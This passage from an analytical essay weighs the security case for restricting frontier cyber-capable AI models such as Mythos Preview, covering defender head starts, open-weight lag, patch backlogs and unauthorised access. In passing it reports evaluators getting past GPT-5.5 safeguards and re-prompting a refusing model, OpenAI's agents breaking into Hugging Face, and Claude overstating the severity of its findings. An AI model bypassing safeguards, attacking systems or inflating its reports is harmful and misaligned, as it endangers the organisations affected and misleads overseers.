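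The opposing claim, that controls send customers to rivals, is plausible but has weaker evidence. Macron was making a prediction, and the OpenRouter figure could reflect low prices, fear of a cut-off, or both. The best test would compare foreign companies' spending on American and Chinese models before and after June 2026. If use of Chinese models rose among companies that had relied on Fable but changed little among similar companies that had not, that would be good evidence that the order drove customers away.

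The two claims also concern different measures. A lab that blocks fraudulent accounts loses few customers it wanted, and limiting a Chinese developer's access to chips doesn't interrupt anybody's use of Claude. The June order interrupted it for every customer, and there is no sign that it slowed a Chinese lab. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable returned, and the new model went to the top of a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A government that wanted to preserve the lead without frightening customers would have good reason to prefer measures aimed at rival developers.

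Anthropic's ownership rule targets Chinese developers but also turns away Chinese-owned subsidiaries that only want to use Claude in their business, and these companies can easily buy from a Chinese lab instead. Anthropic could keep some of these customers by admitting subsidiaries that accept identity checks and monitoring, but it would then have to trust that their parent companies were not collecting Claude's answers.

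## Does limiting access make AI safer?

The main safety argument for restricting a model, and the one behind Project Glasswing, is that defenders who get it first can repair software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes this head start as an "asymmetric advantage" for the defenders who matter most.

The benefit of limiting access depends on how long the ability stays exclusive, how quickly repairs spread, and which organisations have access. A long head start achieves little if nobody installs the repairs, and quick repairs at 200 organisations may not help a hospital that runs different software.

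### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 computer systems each have a flaw that only the restricted model can find. Organisations with access to the model own 1,000 of them, and everyone else owns the other 9,000. Each month, the organisations with access repair 30% of their systems that are still exposed. Outsiders repair only 5% of theirs, because they can't run the model on their own software, though they can install updates from suppliers that have it.

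After *t* months, the share of systems still exposed is 0.7ᵗ inside the group and 0.95ᵗ outside it.

| Systems still exposed (invented figures) | At the start | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the group | 1,000 | 240 | 82 |
| Outside the group | 9,000 | 7,331 | 6,285 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,571 | 6,367 |

If defenders had no head start, all 10,000 systems would be exposed to attackers. If attackers got an equal model after four months, about 7,600 systems would still be exposed, nearly all of them outside the group. Another three months would reduce that number by about 1,200.

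Faster repairs could help more than a longer wait. If outsiders repaired 10% of their exposed systems each month, 6,145 systems would remain exposed after four months, fewer than after seven months at the slower rate. Adding another 1,000 system owners to the group at the start would leave 6,996 exposed after four months, but it would create more accounts that somebody could misuse.

Repairs also create a danger that the example leaves out. Attackers can see what a software update changed and work backwards to the flaw. American Banker reported a warning from the European Central Bank (ECB) that AI had drastically shortened the time this takes. An outsider who is slow to install an update may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

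### How long does the head start last?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unmatched at hacking for only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, April 2026, and AISI found it about as capable at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, so not every attacker got the same tool. But the head start gained by limiting access to Mythos Preview now depended partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and AISI had found a way past them.

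The head start ends more decisively when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest normally required a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. That comparison gives the four-month end of the range.

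The longer figure comes from simulated attacks, including The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had only a few simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models' built-in refusals did little to hinder the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task. Price was not an obstacle either, since a full-length run of a simulation cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for either Opus model.

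Other testers reached broadly similar conclusions. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, measured the lag for the later GLM-5.3. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier", according to Aspen Digital.

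If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. But AISI had measured the lag using models from before Mythos, and it warned that the result did not predict whether open developers could match the larger jump that followed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not matched that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models.

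Each stronger closed model also starts a new race to find and repair flaws. A company that had repaired every flaw Mythos Preview found could still have others that only GPT-6.2 Astra can find. AISI wrote in December that it had no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow, The Jakarta Post reported. Britain's NCSC now advises organisations to repair vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security.

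### How many flaws have defenders repaired?

The restricted models have helped defenders find flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Glasswing partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired in total.

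Information is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans this code with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The table combines May figures from The Decoder with figures from Anthropic's dashboard, updated in November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
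|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. In May Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. It also said it misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them. Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that several had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

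The 90-day period can no longer explain much of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches in November had fixed flaws reported by May, more than half of those early reports would still have lacked a known patch. The real figure is uncertain because Anthropic later found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them.

A patch also protects only those who install it. On the dashboard, "patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, which Anthropic says doesn't guarantee wide use. The count therefore overstates how many systems are safe, although one patch to a popular program can eventually protect millions.

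#### What outsiders found in the figures

For each finding, Anthropic publishes a code calculated from the full details. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can use the code to check that they have not been altered. Outsiders have used this public ledger to test some of Anthropic's claims.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger nearly five months after Glasswing began. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information. The dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, but he found only 202 in the ledger that were fixed. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic withholds some details until a flaw's disclosure period ends, but Garrity also suspected poor review.

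He also found that Claude overstated the severity of the flaws. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Another 18 flaws had been repaired before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that some findings become outdated while they wait for review.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. That is much worse than Anthropic's overall record, in which outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But five reports are a small sample, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers do not plan to fix.

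#### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger numbers for repairs made with Codex Security, which has scanned more than 30,000 collections of code since March. By June 22, human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's automated checks had marked more than 500,000 as fixed. The totals do not separate serious flaws from minor ones, and the announcement did not list individual repairs for outsiders to check.

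OpenAI's customers could also repair their own code, whereas Anthropic had to wait for volunteers to repair the open-source code it had checked. Anthropic saw the same difference between its own customers and those volunteers. Users of its Claude Security product repaired over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A company that controls its own code may therefore gain more from a good public model than a volunteer gains from a list of flaws found by a stronger model.

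OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to help the volunteers by working with the security firm Trail of Bits and paying experts to check reports and patches before maintainers see them. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches. More than 30 projects have agreed to take part, far fewer than the 680 to which Anthropic has reported flaws.

These programmes count flaws found and repaired, but not attacks prevented. A British official named Chichester offered some support for the head-start argument in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. He said the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, and that frontier models were finding them "before the adversary does". The Jakarta Post reported that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British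 government department had recently suffered AI-assisted attacks. It did not identify the models or flaws involved, so these attacks don't show whether restricting Mythos helped.

### Banks and infrastructure operators left out

JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's launch partners. By May, large American banks with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses Mythos had found, according to The Star's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Banks in the euro area had no access. Frank Elderson, a senior bank supervisor at the ECB, told them that their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more important to act at once.

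Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank wanted European governments to officially request access to Mythos, and thought they should ask the United States rather than Anthropic (The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026)). The June order confirmed that the decision lay with the United States.

A bank without access to Mythos still benefits when Microsoft or Cisco repairs software it uses, and it can search its own code with a public model. But banks depend on decades-old systems that often contain software written only for them. If a public model misses a flaw in that software, no supplier with access to Mythos is likely to find it.

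European officials looked for ways around the problem. The ECB planned to ask American banks with access to share what they had learned with European ones, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Payment Expert (2026) expected Glasswing's findings to reach the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from many countries. A bank can use shared lessons to decide which kinds of flaw to look for, but it still has to find the flaws in its own programs. American banks also have good reason not to describe their weaknesses in detail to competitors.

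OpenAI instead offered direct access, and by late June it had trusted-access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU bodies including ENISA. Foreign infrastructure operators that had joined Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 under the June order and waited longer than American operators to get it back.

Smaller organisations can get some of the benefit through security companies' products, if they can afford them. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more of these companies could use its cyber models, to close what it called a "growing defense gap".

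The American banks' repairs show that access helps those who have it. The harm to outsiders is less certain, because Elderson and Theurer were warning about future attacks rather than describing ones that Mythos would have stopped. A good test would compare how quickly similar banks with and without access found and fixed serious flaws. Despite the exclusion, the ECB pressed banks to repair flaws faster at a time when, according to American Banker, no US financial regulator had issued comparable guidance.

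### When outsiders get in

Unauthorised users can get into a restricted programme on its first day. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since April 7, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and used the access that came with the job to get in. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI.

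SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used Mythos for hacking, and Anthropic had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The known harm was therefore small. But the group had used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared. Its members also got access before CISA did, according to a Tech Brew (2026) headline.

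In the worked example, criminals with the same access could have immediately chosen targets from all 10,000 systems, while the defenders were just starting. To get that access, they would have needed only one careless or dishonest person at a contractor, and every new member of a programme adds staff and suppliers who could leak it.

Labs can reduce the risk of unauthorised access without giving fewer people access. OpenAI, for example, required Daybreak users to log in with physical security keys and added monitoring for unauthorised activity, according to SiliconANGLE. US officials suspect that a group linked to China also gained access to Mythos, but they have published no evidence.

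### Fewer people to notice faults

When a lab restricts a model, fewer people can find its faults. Amazon discovered the Fable 5 bypass soon after the public release, but this is only weak evidence that wide release exposes more faults, because Amazon already had access to Mythos through Glasswing.

Restrictions also make it harder to check a lab's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic refused to release details. AISI's tests contradict him at least in part, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. But his readers could not run the model to see who was right, so they had to rely on Anthropic, its partners or a government tester. Garrity could show that Claude exaggerated the severity of its findings only because Anthropic had published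 enough data.

Defenders may also want open-weight models because nobody can take them away. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, called this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

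An open model helped Hugging Face defend itself, but Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff. A hospital that downloaded GLM-5.2 would still need people who knew how to use it, and would face attackers who had downloaded it too.

### Cooperation between governments

Restrictions might also make governments less willing to work together. The clearest evidence is that AISI lost testing time after the June order and again in the autumn.

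Even so, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July, weeks after the June order. Cooperation was easier in this case because the model was Chinese, its developer planned to publish the weights, and neither government could gain an advantage by keeping it from the other. The assessment shows that the order did not end their joint work, but they might not share an American model as readily.

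Nobody has shown that a dangerous fault went unnoticed because AISI lacked access. This would be hard to prove because it would depend on the result of a test that AISI never ran.
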